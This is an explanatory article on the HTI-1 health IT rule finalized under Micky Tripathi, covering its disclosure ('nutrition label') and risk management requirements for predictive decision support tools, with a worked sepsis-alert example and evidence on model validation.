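# Micky Tripathi and the HTI-1 rule's transparency requirements for predictive decision support

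## Tripathi, the certification program and the tools the rule covered

HTI-1 is a United States federal rule on health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, finalized it in December 2023, when Micky Tripathi was National Coordinator. The full text, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), covers topics from data standards to the electronic reporting of disease cases. The part on artificial intelligence requires developers of certified health record software to tell users who built the predictive tools in their products, what data the tools were built on, how well they perform and how the developer manages their risks. Tripathi called this disclosure a "nutrition label". The requirements took effect at the start of 2025, and a later rule, HTI-5, removes them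 as of 28 December 2026.

Tripathi was National Coordinator from 20 January 2021 to 20 January 2025, so the proposal, the final rule and the first compliance deadline all fell within his term. In 2024 HHS also made him its acting chief AI officer, as FedScoop's *HHS names acting chief AI officer as it searches for permanent official* reported. That July, it expanded ONC's responsibilities to cover technology, data and AI policy across the department. According to Healthcare Dive's *HHS reorganizes technology functions, renames ONC*, Tripathi stayed on as head of the enlarged office, which was for a time called ASTP/ONC to reflect his new title, Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy. He has since become chief AI implementation officer at Mayo Clinic. A Mayo spokesperson confirmed the appointment to Becker's for *Former HHS leader to steer Mayo's AI implementation*, and Mayo Clinic's *From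 big ideas to better care* gives him the same title in 2026.

### Voluntary certification and Medicare

President George W. Bush created ONC by executive order in 2004, when fewer than one in ten providers used electronic records. The HITECH Act of 2009 directed the National Coordinator to keep or recognize a voluntary program for certifying health software, and from 2011 the government spent more than $35 billion on incentives for hospitals and doctors to adopt such software. Tripathi's farewell post, ASTP's *Passing the Baton*, reports that at the start of 2025 the program reached 97% of hospitals and almost 80% of ambulatory providers, who treat patients without admitting them.

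ONC writes each certification criterion as a capability that software must have or a duty that its developer must meet. The developer submits its product, which ONC calls a Health IT Module, to a certification body authorized by ONC, which certifies the product for the criteria it satisfies. Some duties last as long as the product stays certified.

No law requires developers to seek certification, but their customers press for it because of Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. Two Medicare programs refer to ONC's criteria: the Promoting Interoperability Program and a part of the Merit-based Incentive Payment System, which ties clinicians' payments to their performance. Participants may have to use updated certified software, and ONC set several HTI-1 deadlines at year's end to match the calendar-year periods over which Medicare measures performance.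 A vendor that gave up certification would put its hospital customers' standing in those programs at risk. ONC also included decision support in its definition of a "Base EHR", the minimum set of capabilities for an electronic health record, so a vendor of complete record systems could not skip that criterion and certify for the rest.

### From guideline citations to learned models

The certification program had covered decision support from the beginning. Congress had defined a qualified electronic health record as one that could, among other things, provide clinical decision support. ONC's first decision support criterion, in 2010, required software to apply clinical rules, raise alerts in real time and report how many alerts users responded to. In 2012 ONC added a requirement to show the source of the advice. HTI-1 replaced the 2015 version of the criterion, § 170.315(a)(9) of the federal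 health regulations.

Under (a)(9), a user could look up four "source attributes" for an alert: a citation for the research or guideline behind it, the developer who turned that guideline into software, the funding source for that technical work, and the release and revision dates. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), a guide to the criterion that replaced (a)(9), puts the same four items first in its longer list for guideline-based tools.

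The four attributes suit written rules. If a reminder is based on a guideline, a sceptical doctor can read the guideline. A model trained on past hospital admissions has no such document. Its reliability depends on whose records it was trained on and whether those patients resemble the current one, and a doctor can't learn either from a citation with a revision date.

Another reason ONC gave was that certified health record software often supplied the data used to train predictive models, and it also delivered their results to clinicians. The software's vendors were building their own models and increasingly opening their systems to models from customers and outside companies. ONC also relied on a 2019 National Academy of Medicine report, which had urged systematic reporting on the data, algorithms and performance of health care AI.

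The replacement criterion, § 170.315(b)(11), is titled "decision support interventions". A decision support intervention (DSI) is a software function that helps a user make a decision about care, such as an alert, an order set or a risk score. ONC dropped the word "clinical", arguing that certified products already supported many decisions beyond traditional clinical ones. It also moved the criterion from the "clinical" group to the "care coordination" group, so developers must submit plans for testing their decision support in real-world use and later report the results.

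Some commenters asked for a separate criterion for predictive tools, on a slower schedule. ONC refused because the existing structure could accommodate the new requirements and much of the required capability already existed. A minority of commenters thought any rule on AI was premature or beyond ONC's authority. On the question of authority, ONC replied that Congress had included decision support in the definition of a health record without specific limits, and had understood that certification criteria would change as technology did. That argument supports a duty to disclose better than it would support a power to approve or reject models, which ONC did not claim.

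### What counts as a predictive DSI

ONC defines a predictive DSI as technology that helps people make decisions by using an algorithm or model that has learned relationships from training data. What the tool produces may be a prediction, a classification, a recommendation, an evaluation or an analysis. The proposed definition included the phrases "intended" to support decisions and "training or example data". ONC dropped both from the final text and described the result as more exacting but not markedly different.

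An evidence-based DSI, by contrast, applies rules that people set in advance, typically from clinical research or guidelines. Under (b)(11), the term covers only tools that the software actively presents to users during clinical work, that relate to patient care, and that do not meet the predictive definition. It excludes rules that run in the background to manage resources or business processes.

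The classification depends on how a tool got its logic, not on its purpose, level of risk or maker.

A model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a clear example of the tools the rule covered. Developers train such models on large sets of patient records, often with logistic regression or machine learning, and the models produce predictions that clinicians may act on.

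Published risk scores are harder to classify because many look like simple arithmetic. ONC lists LACE+, an index that estimates a patient's risk of early death or urgent readmission after leaving hospital, among the likely predictive DSIs because it was derived from data. ONC also counts APACHE IV as predictive. That model estimates the risk of death in intensive care and was first trained and validated on more than 100,000 patients in 45 hospitals. ONC regards SOFA, a score for organ failure, as likely evidence-based because experts set its points by consensus. One commenter wanted to limit the definition of predictive DSIs to machine learning and to predictions not already common in medical practice, which would have excluded LACE+, but ONC declined.

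A guideline reminder counts as evidence-based rather than predictive because it isn't trained on data. ONC's example recommends a follow-up appointment within 12 weeks, in line with the US Preventive Services Task Force's recommendations on screening and prevention.

Large language models were more contentious. Several commenters objected that a definition wide enough to include systems like ChatGPT would cover companies that make general-purpose AI. ONC kept them in, reasoning that a model that drafts clinical notes supports a decision about what to document and would likely be a predictive DSI. It also reasoned that such models learn largely by predicting the next word in a text, so an evaluator can check their predictions against the real text. ONC excluded models that rely only on unsupervised learning, which group similar records without any known outcome, because their validity and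 fairness would be difficult or impossible to assess. Accuracy at predicting words is a rather thin basis for judging a drafted note, because a very accurate model can still record a symptom that the patient never mentioned. ONC partly conceded this, adding that evaluation for the specific use "may also be beneficial", and it called the required disclosures a floor on which developers could build.

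ONC's reasoning about administrative tools plainly extends to no-show predictors, which estimate whether a patient will miss an appointment, though its text does not name them. Many commenters had asked ONC to exclude administrative tools by inserting the word "clinical". ONC answered that scheduling models had already harmed patients, citing a 2021 study by Samorani and colleagues on machine learning and racial bias in appointment scheduling. A no-show predictor that learned from past attendance would thus very probably be a predictive DSI, while a clinic's standing rule to double-book Monday mornings would not. ONC drew the same distinction for software that routes patients' messages, which is likely predictive if it learned from who had answered similar messages before and likely not if it follows fixed rules about message types.

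Others pressed for a tiered scheme limited to high-risk tools. ONC rejected this, arguing that risk is hard to define for tools that often act indirectly but may affect millions of people, and that its decision support criterion had, with narrow exceptions, never depended on intended use. It also refused to exempt software that the Food and Drug Administration regulates as a medical device, reasoning that the two agencies have separate powers and that a device maker would already have much of the required information. The same disclosure list therefore applies to a tool that routes messages and a model that predicts sepsis, although a bad prediction about sepsis can do far more harm.

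ONC qualified every classification in its main list of eleven examples with the word "likely". In later guidance, ONC explained that the developer must determine whether a tool meets the definition, and that ONC does not assess particular products. In a borderline case, the developer therefore makes the first judgment on whether it has to write a disclosure.

### Which tools a developer answers for

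The definition alone would have covered a vast number of tools, including many that health record vendors neither made nor chose. A different phrase limits the rule's scope, and its wording in the final rule differs sharply from the April 2023 proposal.

Under that proposal, a developer would have attested "yes" or "no" to whether its product "enables or interfaces with" predictive DSIs. A product enabled a tool if the tool's calculation ran inside the product, no matter who had written the tool. A product interfaced with an outside tool if it launched the tool or delivered the tool's output to users. A developer that answered "yes" would have taken on the disclosure and risk management duties for all such tools.

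Developers replied that they could not know whether customers had connected predictive models to their software. Hospitals connect outside applications through the standard data interfaces that certified software must offer, often with no contract between the application's maker and the software's developer. A developer might truthfully attest "no" and find months later that a single customer had connected a model. To be safe, nearly every developer would have had to attest "yes" and then get technical details from companies with no obligation to provide them. ONC accepted the objection, dropped the attestation and limited the duties to predictive tools "supplied by" the developer within its certified product.

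A developer supplies a tool if it wrote the tool or includes someone else's in what it offers customers. By supplying the tool, it takes on what ONC calls "stewardship and accountability". A developer is therefore responsible for the publicly available LACE+ formula if it builds the formula into its product, and for another company's language model if it incorporates one. Tools from a developer's subsidiary count as the developer's own.

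If a hospital builds its own sepsis model or buys one from an outside company, the vendor has no such duty, even if the model draws its data from the vendor's software and its output appears on the vendor's screens. The hospital has no duty under (b)(11) either. A vendor doesn't have to offer any predictive DSIs to be certified, but if it starts to supply them after certification, it must then meet all applicable requirements.

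Vendors of certified software must provide fields in which authorized users can record and change the source attributes of any predictive DSI, including those from the hospital or a third party. ONC hoped that this would help clinicians who use home-grown models without knowing how their colleagues built or tested them. But it did not require anyone to fill in the fields for models that the vendor did not supply. If two hospitals ran the same sepsis model in the same certified record system, but one got it from the record vendor and the other bought it separately, only the first would be sure to find a description attached.

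The change made the rule workable for vendors, and it is hard to see how ONC could have enforced the original version fairly. But it left a large gap. For tools a hospital obtains from outside its record vendor, which are the ones the vendor can tell it least about, HTI-1 provides only a blank form. In exchange for the narrower scope, ONC added a requirement that developers keep the information about the tools they supply up to date.

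### The timetable

ONC proposed HTI-1 in April 2023, released the final rule on 13 December 2023 and published it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 9 January 2024. The rule took effect on 11 March 2024, the date given in ONC's *Overview and Key Dates* (2024). The printed rule mistakenly gives 8 February, and a correction in the Federal Register (2024) changed the date. Under the Congressional Review Act, a major rule cannot take effect until 60 days after its publication or its receipt by Congress, whichever is later, and Congress received this one on 10 January.

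Developers who wanted their products to keep meeting the Base EHR definition had to certify them to (b)(11) by 31 December 2024. By then they also had to be applying risk management practices to each predictive DSI they supplied, and to have given their certification body a public link to a summary of those practices.

The old criterion, (a)(9), expired on 1 January 2025. From that day, developers had a continuing duty to review their source attributes, risk management practices and public summaries, and to update them as necessary. ONC had allowed extra time for nearly every other standard and criterion in HTI-1. It kept the proposed schedule for decision support because the technology was changing quickly and because the delays elsewhere would free developers to work on decision support. Tripathi left office on 20 January 2025.

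## What developers had to disclose and how they had to manage risk

For predictive DSIs, HTI-1 replaced the old list of four source attributes with a list of 31. ONC's resource guide to the criterion (2024) groups them into nine categories, from the tool's maker to its update schedule. ONC later called them the "AI model card" requirements, according to the law firm Covington's summary of the proposed repeal, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026).

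### The 31 attributes and the shorter list

The first four attributes are the developer's name and contact details, who funded the technical work, what value the tool produces, and whether that value is a prediction, a classification, a recommendation or something else. The four that cover the tool's purpose are its intended use, its intended patients, its intended users and its role in the decision, for instance whether it informs, augments or replaces clinical management. The developer also describes tasks, situations or populations where users should be cautious, along with known risks, limitations and inappropriate uses.

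Four attributes concern the training data and the model's inputs. The developer gives the criteria for selecting the training records and discloses whether the model uses any of nine kinds of patient data as inputs: race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social determinants of health such as housing, and health status assessments. It also describes how well the training data represent different groups of patients and how relevant those data are to the setting where it expects customers to use the tool. Two more attributes cover what the developer did to make the output fair and to manage or reduce bias.

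External validation tests a model on data from outside the source of its training and test data, because a model can do well on patients from the hospitals that supplied its training records and badly on patients elsewhere. The developer reports where this testing took place, who did it and how, and which groups the external data represent.

The results come under a separate heading with five attributes. Two cover validity and fairness in test data from the same source as the training data, and two cover validity and fairness in external data. The fifth covers references to studies of whether using the tool reduced deaths, illness, length of stay or other outcomes, since accurate predictions don't necessarily help patients.

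The last six attributes cover the tool after release. The developer describes how, and how often, it monitors the tool's validity and fairness, and reports the results for both on local data, meaning data from the place that uses the tool. It also describes how often it updates the tool and corrects its performance after finding a problem.

The list for evidence-based DSIs has 13 attributes. Four come from the old criterion: citation, developer, funding source and dates. The other nine cover nine kinds of patient data, such as race. A developer has to say when a DSI uses one of them but not when it doesn't. This shorter list doesn't cover training data, validation or performance.

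ONC required a feedback function for evidence-based tools but not for predictive ones. Certified software must let users give electronic feedback on evidence-based tools, and must let the customer export a record of who responded to an alert, when, where and what they did. A hospital could also learn a lot from how often its staff override a predictive tool's sepsis score.

In March 2025, citing an executive order of the new administration, ONC told developers that certified products no longer needed to support data on sexual orientation or gender identity. Both items remained in the text of the regulation.

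### Fields, contents and updates

Under HTI-1, providing a field for an attribute, filling it in, and keeping it current are separate duties.

Every product certified to (b)(11) must have 31 fields for predictive tools and 13 for evidence-based ones, even if its vendor supplies no predictive tools. In the final rule, ONC argued that building the predictive fields would probably not be much more work than building the evidence-based ones.

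A developer must fill in the fields only for tools it supplies. The descriptions must be complete, up to date and in plain language, which ONC describes as language the intended audience can readily understand and use. ONC left developers to work out the layout with their customers.

A separate provision, § 170.402(b)(4), requires developers to keep the entries current but sets no fixed interval for reviews. ONC reasoned that models and data change over time, and that bias and inaccuracies are likely to appear after a tool goes into use. If a customer tests a supplied tool for fairness on its own patients and the developer knows the result, the developer must add it to the label.

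Software must show the label to "a limited set of identified users" chosen by the customer, but the label is not public. A hospital may choose a few administrators, or include front-line clinicians as well. An ONC explainer, *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024), specifies that clients, not developers, decide whether to restrict access. A hospital's choice may therefore leave a nurse who receives a sepsis alert without access to the label that describes it.

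Authorized users can edit the listed attributes and, for predictive tools, add attributes that the regulation doesn't mention. In ONC's example, a hospital tests a model at installation and again three months later, without the developer's knowledge, and can replace the old local result with the new one. The developer is not responsible for the accuracy of anything a user changes.

For tools that a customer builds or buys elsewhere, the vendor only has to provide the fields for source attributes. One commenter worried that a laboratory test might be covered by the rule if an algorithm produced its result and certified software delivered it to the doctor. ONC replied that such a test would generally fall outside the vendor's responsibility unless the vendor supplied the predictive tool. ONC had also proposed requiring software to indicate clearly when source attributes from other parties were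 unavailable, but it did not finalize that requirement, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. The fields for a purchased model can therefore be empty without any notice that information is missing.

For tools the vendor supplies, the software must show when information is missing. Developers may mark 11 of the 31 attributes as not available:

- all four on the external validation process;
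- validity and fairness in external data, and references to studies of outcomes;
- validity and fairness in local data;
- both attributes on the schedule for updates and corrections.

The regulation includes the update schedule in these exceptions, but the charts in ONC's guides omit it. Most of the exceptions make sense, since a developer can't report a test that nobody has run. The exception for the update schedule is harder to justify because the developer sets that schedule.

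As first written, the rule required complete information for the other 20 attributes. But ONC accepted that some developers could not meet this standard, particularly for models taken from published research. A vendor that builds LACE+ or APACHE IV into its product may have no access to the original training data, and so be unable to describe which groups they represent. In September 2024, ONC added guidance that software should show "Unknown" wherever a source attribute is unavailable. Developers should exercise due diligence first, and add the information if they find it later. This was a sensible concession for decades-old formulas, but it weakened the distinction between required and optional attributes because the guidance sets no standard for how hard a developer has to look.

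If a large language model takes only free text as input, ONC allows its developer to state that variables such as race, ethnicity and language were not included in the training data. Clinical notes often mention these details, so the model could still have learned from them, and hospitals learn mainly about the format of the data from such a statement.

### A label for an invented sepsis alert

Suppose a health record vendor supplies a sepsis alert. The table shows part of its label. The tool, hospitals and figures are all invented.

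| Source attribute | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Alert for possible sepsis; a classification |
| Intended patients | Adult inpatients |
| Role in the decision | Informs; a nurse examines the patient after each alert |
| Known limitations | Few patients admitted for planned surgery in the training data |
| Criteria for training data | Adults admitted through the emergency departments of three teaching hospitals; 5% had sepsis |
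| Relevance of training data to intended setting | Closest to emergency admissions at large hospitals |
| External validation process | Not available |
| Validity in test data from the same source | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 90% |
| Fairness in test data from the same source | Sensitivity 79% in women, 81% in men |
| Validity in external data | Not available |
| Validity in local data | Not available |
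| Frequency of updates | Not available |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the tool raises an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom it raises none. Both figures look respectable, but neither is the number a nurse would most want, which is the chance that a given alert is right. That depends on how common sepsis is among the patients the tool monitors:

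share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Among 10,000 patients like those in the training data, 5%, or 500, would have sepsis. The tool would raise an alert for 400 of them, and false alerts for 10% of the 9,500 patients without sepsis, or 950. About 30% of the 1,350 alerts would be right.

Now suppose a community hospital turns the alert on across all its adult wards, where many patients are in for planned surgery and only 1% have sepsis. Among 10,000 patients, 100 have sepsis and the tool catches 80. It also raises false alerts for 990 of the other 9,900, so only about 7.5% of its 1,070 alerts are correct. The tool is as sensitive and specific as before, but nurses now examine about 13 patients for each real case instead of three or four.

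A hospital could predict this from the label, though not from the performance figures alone. The entries on the criteria for the training data, the relevance of those data to the intended setting and the known limitations show that the developer built the tool on data from emergency patients, who are sicker than this hospital's typical patient. A pharmacist or quality officer who knew the local rate of sepsis could quickly finish the calculation.

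The example makes the rule look slightly more useful than it is. The hypothetical developer chose to disclose that the condition's prevalence was 5%, but prevalence is not one of the 31 attributes. ONC also did not specify how to measure validity. A developer could leave out sensitivity and specificity and report only the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a single number for how well a model ranks patients with a condition above those without it. A hospital could not calculate the share of correct alerts from that number.

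The arithmetic also holds only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new hospital, and they may not. The best evidence would be results from external or local data, but a developer may mark those attributes as not available. The hospital can run its own test and record the result in the local validity field, but HTI-1 doesn't require this.

### Intervention risk management

A developer must describe its predictive tools and manage their risks. HTI-1 calls managing these risks "intervention risk management" and requires it for every predictive DSI the developer supplies, but not for evidence-based tools. It consists of risk analysis, risk mitigation and governance.

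In the risk analysis, the developer examines potential risks and adverse impacts connected with eight characteristics:

- validity;
- reliability;
- robustness;
- fairness;
- intelligibility;
- safety;
- security;
- privacy.

These topics come from the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ONC suggests that developers estimate how likely and how serious each harm would be, where it would come from, and whether it would affect individuals, groups or society. For the hypothetical sepsis alert, a developer might list the drop in correct alerts on low-risk wards under validity. Under safety, it might list the risk that nurses who have answered a dozen false alarms will respond more slowly to the next alert.

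Risk mitigation means acting on the results of the risk analysis. ONC's suggestions include ranking the risks, controlling changes to the model, revalidating it periodically, consulting subject matter experts and having a way to switch a tool off when it is used in ways the developer did not intend. The sepsis developer might advise customers to limit the alert to emergency admissions, or raise the alert threshold and accept that the tool will miss more cases.

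Governance covers the policies and controls for risk analysis and mitigation, and the rule specifically includes how the developer acquires, manages and uses data. ONC encourages developers to set out who is responsible for what, what expertise and authority those people have, and how problems reach management. Developers should also check that staff carry out this work as the policies describe.

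A developer must analyze the eight characteristics, mitigate the risks it identifies and have governance policies in operation, but it can choose its own methods. ONC recommended the NIST framework and several other guides, including one on applying a medical device risk standard to machine learning, but didn't require any of them. It also allowed developers to apply more rigor to some tools than to others, so a developer can put far more effort into managing the risks of a sepsis model than those of a message router, even though both have the same list of attributes.

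### Public summaries and what certifiers checked

Developers must publish a summary of their risk management practices at a link that anyone can open without "any preconditions or additional steps". Under § 170.402(b)(4), they must review both the practices and the summaries.

ONC largely let developers decide how much detail to include in the summary. In response to concerns about intellectual property, it confirmed that developers need not include code, how they tuned the model, or how they selected and used individual input variables. A patient can read in general terms how a vendor manages the risks of its predictive tools, but has no right under the rule to see the sensitivity of the sepsis alert used on them. That figure appears on the label, which only users chosen by the hospital can see.

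Certification bodies checked rather little. A developer attests that its product conforms to (b)(11), and the certification body verifies that the attestation was made. As of May 2024, according to ONC, the criterion had no test tool, test procedure or testing requirement, although a certification body could ask for further documents to support the attestation. The older decision support criterion had worked the same way. A certification body must also review the risk management summary before issuing a certificate, and then post the summary to ONC's public list of certified products.

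Developers do have to test how usable the new functions are. A separate criterion requires them to follow a user-centered design process for decision support, and ONC expected this to cover new functions such as editing source attributes. This testing can show whether users can find and change an entry, but it can't establish that the entry is true.

HTI-1 set no minimum performance for any predictive tool, and neither ONC nor the certification bodies approved any model under it. ONC wrote that its requirements were "not aimed at approving or guaranteeing the quality" of predictive tools. An alert that is wrong more than nine times in ten can meet every disclosure requirement if its label is complete and accurate. The hospital decides whether to use it.

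## FAVES and the case for a nutrition label

ONC said the disclosed information should help a hospital judge whether a predictive tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe, or FAVES. The name came from a series of blog posts in 2022 and 2023. In one, which Health IT Answers republished as *Two Sides of the AI/ML Coin in Health Care*, ONC's staff wrote that they had "taken to calling" high-quality, low-risk predictive tools FAVES. ONC's Jeff Smith later described the five qualities as "our quality framework for predictive algorithms in healthcare", according to Healthcare IT News' *HTI-1 final rule now in effect, with an eye on AI*.

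### The five qualities

An ONC presentation to a subgroup of its advisory committee in April 2023 defined each term:

- Fair: the model shows no prejudice or favoritism based on a person's or group's inherent or acquired characteristics, and its use has a similar impact across groups.
- Appropriate: the model is well matched to the contexts and populations in which people apply it.
- Valid: the model has been shown to estimate its target accurately and as expected, in both internal and external data.
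- Effective: the model has demonstrated benefit in real-world conditions.
- Safe: the model has no unacceptable risks, and its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks.

A model can be valid without being effective, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a model accurately ranks patients by their risk of returning to hospital within 30 days, and does so at several hospitals. The model is valid, but if the hospital that buys it has no nurses to follow up with the high-risk patients, just as many of them will come back, so it is not effective there. *Prognosis and prognostic research*, a BMJ article on models that predict the course of illness, also discusses what evidence beyond validation practitioners need before they can confidently apply a model to their patients.

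Appropriateness and safety are also separate criteria. A rural clinic might use a no-show model built on city patients to decide which patients get an extra text reminder. The model is a poor match for the clinic, but a wrong prediction does little harm because it only affects who gets the extra text. A model that recommends insulin doses could suit a hospital's patients well and still be unsafe if its rare errors send someone's blood sugar dangerously low.

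A valid model can be unfair. In December 2023, Tripathi described a California provider that had used an algorithm to find patients who were likely to miss appointments, and then double- or triple-booked their slots. Patients without reliable transport were more likely to be flagged, and they could wait for hours if they turned up. Accurate predictions would not have fixed this, because the harm came from how the provider used them. If no prejudice went into such a tool, it might meet the first half of ONC's definition of fair but fail the second half, which concerns the tool's impact on different groups.

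### An aim, not a test

Certification did not require a product to be fair, appropriate, valid, effective or safe. ONC reasoned that fixed measures or thresholds would be premature because industry groups and academics were still developing ways to evaluate these five qualities and had not reached consensus. Users were to decide "based on their own judgment" whether a tool was acceptable. Some commenters wanted the rule to require more, and one objected that the proposal did not require developers to test tools for equity across patient populations. ONC answered that users would be able to see whether anyone had tested a model for fairness, though the rule did not require them to check.

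ONC's definitions of "valid" and "effective" require more evidence than its disclosure rule did, because developers could mark both external results and outcome studies as not available. A label could therefore comply with the rule without providing enough evidence to judge the tool valid or effective.

### Where the comparison came from

Researchers designed labels for models before ONC took up the idea. HTI-1 cites a 2019 paper by Mitchell and colleagues on "model cards" and a 2020 paper by Sendak and colleagues on "model facts" labels for clinicians. A later template, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Model Facts* (2025), has spaces for a model's target population, the place and period of its training data, and any sensitive attributes among its inputs.

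"Shouldn't we, as a society, demand a nutrition label on our algorithms?" John Halamka, president of Mayo Clinic Platform, asked at the 2021 conference of HIMSS, a health technology association, according to Health Populi. He imagined an excellent algorithm for reading heart tracings, trained on data from a million Scandinavian Lutherans, and wondered whether it would work in Spain. His label would describe the training data by race, ethnicity, gender, geography and income, among other things, and give a statistical measure of how well the algorithm would work for a particular population.

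Tripathi adopted both the phrase and the example. In June 2023 he called for "a standardized nutrition label for an algorithm" in an interview for FedScoop's *Regulations to govern use of AI in health records could come later*. He said a user in San Juan, Puerto Rico, might learn that an algorithm had been trained on data from the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota and question whether it suited local patients. He repeated the phrase to a House committee on 13 December 2023, the day ONC released the final rule. Two days later, at ONC's annual meeting, he told the story again, this time with "a million blond Lutherans in Rochester, Minnesota", and credited Halamka. He also said of the label, "we can talk about whether that analogy works or not", in the same conversation, which the podcast Tradeoffs recorded.

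### Tripathi's argument

Across these appearances, and in ONC's own posts, the case for the label rests on four claims:

1. Hospitals and clinicians lack basic facts about the predictive models in their record systems.
2. A model's quality depends on local patients and local use, so the people who use it have to judge it.
3. If every developer discloses the same things, buyers can compare tools and better tools will win.
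4. The government can require this through certification without approving or rejecting any model.

ONC explained the lack of information using the economic idea of a "market for lemons", after the slang for a bad used car. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay extra for a good one, so sellers of good cars leave the market. ONC's *Back to the Future*, another post in the series, compared this market to the one for predictive tools. The April 2023 presentation gave two standard remedies. An authority can certify quality, as medical licensing boards do, or sellers can be required to disclose it, as with food labels and used-car history reports.

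ONC chose disclosure, and Smith's account suggests that the agency's powers shaped the choice, since ONC is not a safety regulator like the Food and Drug Administration and its staff had asked what they could do through certification. ONC also learned from banking, where information about a model's validation had not been enough to ensure that firms built good models and used them properly, so HTI-1 paired the label with risk management duties.

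The label was also meant to increase the use of AI. Tripathi told the House committee that providers were slow to adopt AI because they worried it was a "black box", and that the rule was "designed to spur adoption" by building trust. In his oral testimony, which ONC posted as *Leveraging Agency Expertise to Foster American AI Leadership and Innovation*, he called the department "AI optimists" but said its approach in health care should be "don't trust without verifying". At a Reuters conference in May 2024, he again predicted that the rule would increase adoption and added that disclosure would let developers stand out from competitors, according to MedCity News' *ONC Chief* (2024).

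The adoption claim looks doubtful. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their record systems in 2024, up from 66% in 2023, based on the American Hospital Association's annual technology survey. Developers did not have to supply labels until the end of 2024, so a lack of labels had not stopped most hospitals from using these tools. It may still have put off individual clinicians, whom the survey did not count.

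### Did buyers lack basic facts?

The best evidence that they did is an audit by Lu and colleagues (2022), *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor*. The vendor was Epic, whose record system many large American hospitals use. The researchers checked Epic's documents for 12 models against 15 published guidelines on what a model's documentation should contain. The typical document covered about two-fifths of the applicable items. The documents often lacked information on external validation and fairness.

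The audit covered one vendor, and buyers could do without some of the items in the 15 overlapping guidelines, but hospitals depend heavily on their record vendors for models. Of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 80% used models from their record vendor and 50% used models they had developed themselves, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* Clinicians had also asked for the missing information. ONC's April 2023 post *Increasing the Transparency and Trustworthiness of AI in Health Care* describes an advisory committee hearing the year before, where panelists said clinicians needed to know that someone had evaluated a product in their setting of care, that its training data reflected their patients, and that monitoring would continue.

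The audit predates HTI-1, which required developers to show such gaps on the labels of the tools they supplied.

### Does quality depend on the hospital?

In his written testimony, *Statement of Micky Tripathi* (2023), Tripathi argued that even well-designed models can become unreliable when local patients differ from those in the training data, when the data shift over time, or when staff change how they work or record information. The statisticians Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue similarly in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that one good external validation can't show that a model will work where a hospital intends to use it, because patients and measurement procedures vary between places and change over time.

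Epic's sepsis model became the best-known example. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of the stays. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

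The study also bears on effectiveness. Among the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics. In most of the other cases it caught, doctors had already acted.

These figures strongly support the claim that a model's quality varies by site, but they give less support to the label. Epic had performance figures before the Michigan test, and a disclosure rule would have put them on a label, where they would have looked reassuring. A hospital exposed the problem by running the model on its own records. The Michigan results don't describe the current product, because Epic released a reworked version in 2022. Epic advised hospitals to train that version on their own patients' data before use, which concedes that local patients affect how well it works.

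A Health Affairs study examined how many hospitals run such tests, using the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, in which 1,696 hospitals reported using AI or predictive models in their record systems. MedTech Dive reported that 61% of those hospitals had evaluated models for accuracy on their own data. Only 44% had done so for bias, the figure highlighted in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025). Self-reported figures like these tend to overstate how much testing hospitals do, and these date from before HTI-1 took effect.

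Tripathi was right that someone has to judge a model locally, but in 2023 many hospitals were not doing it. A hospital that runs no test has little to go on except the vendor's description, so the description is more valuable there. It is also more dangerous if staff treat a completed label as proof that the model works on their wards.

### Measured quantities and developers' prose

A food label gives grams and calories per serving, so shoppers can compare two jars of mayonnaise at a glance. For most of the 31 attributes on ONC's label, developers write descriptions of their own products. Only six attributes are results from testing a model's validity or fairness, and because ONC didn't specify which measures to use, a buyer may be unable to compare two developers' figures. Anyone can have a food's contents tested by a laboratory, but a hospital has no practical way to check a developer's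 account of its training data.

Dan Gorenstein, who interviewed Tripathi at ONC's meeting, pressed him on this. Tripathi replied that the industry had no consensus on how to measure fairness, that several approaches were reasonable, and that if ONC tried to choose one now, "we would be precisely wrong". He argued that good standards usually emerge when people with a problem to solve try different formats until only a few remain, and that the government can then settle on one. James Ellzy, an executive at the record vendor Oracle Health, said he had arrived wanting more standards up front and that Tripathi had changed his mind.

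The difficulty over fairness is real, because choosing a measure means choosing which kind of unfairness to look for. Ellzy said Oracle looked for predictions that held true across patient groups, but a no-show model could pass that test and still leave poorer patients waiting longest. The reply works less well for accuracy. ONC could have required every developer of an alert to report its sensitivity, its specificity and the share of patients with the condition, and still let them add other measures. Without common figures, the claim that buyers could compare tools rested mostly on hopes for later versions of the label.

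Tripathi made a more modest argument that holds despite the objection. He said a hospital could compare an algorithm with "all these fields filled out" to one whose entries were "pretty spotty", and draw its own conclusions about the developer. That gives developers a reason to run the missing tests, although it also rewards those who describe weak evidence well.

### Who can interpret a label?

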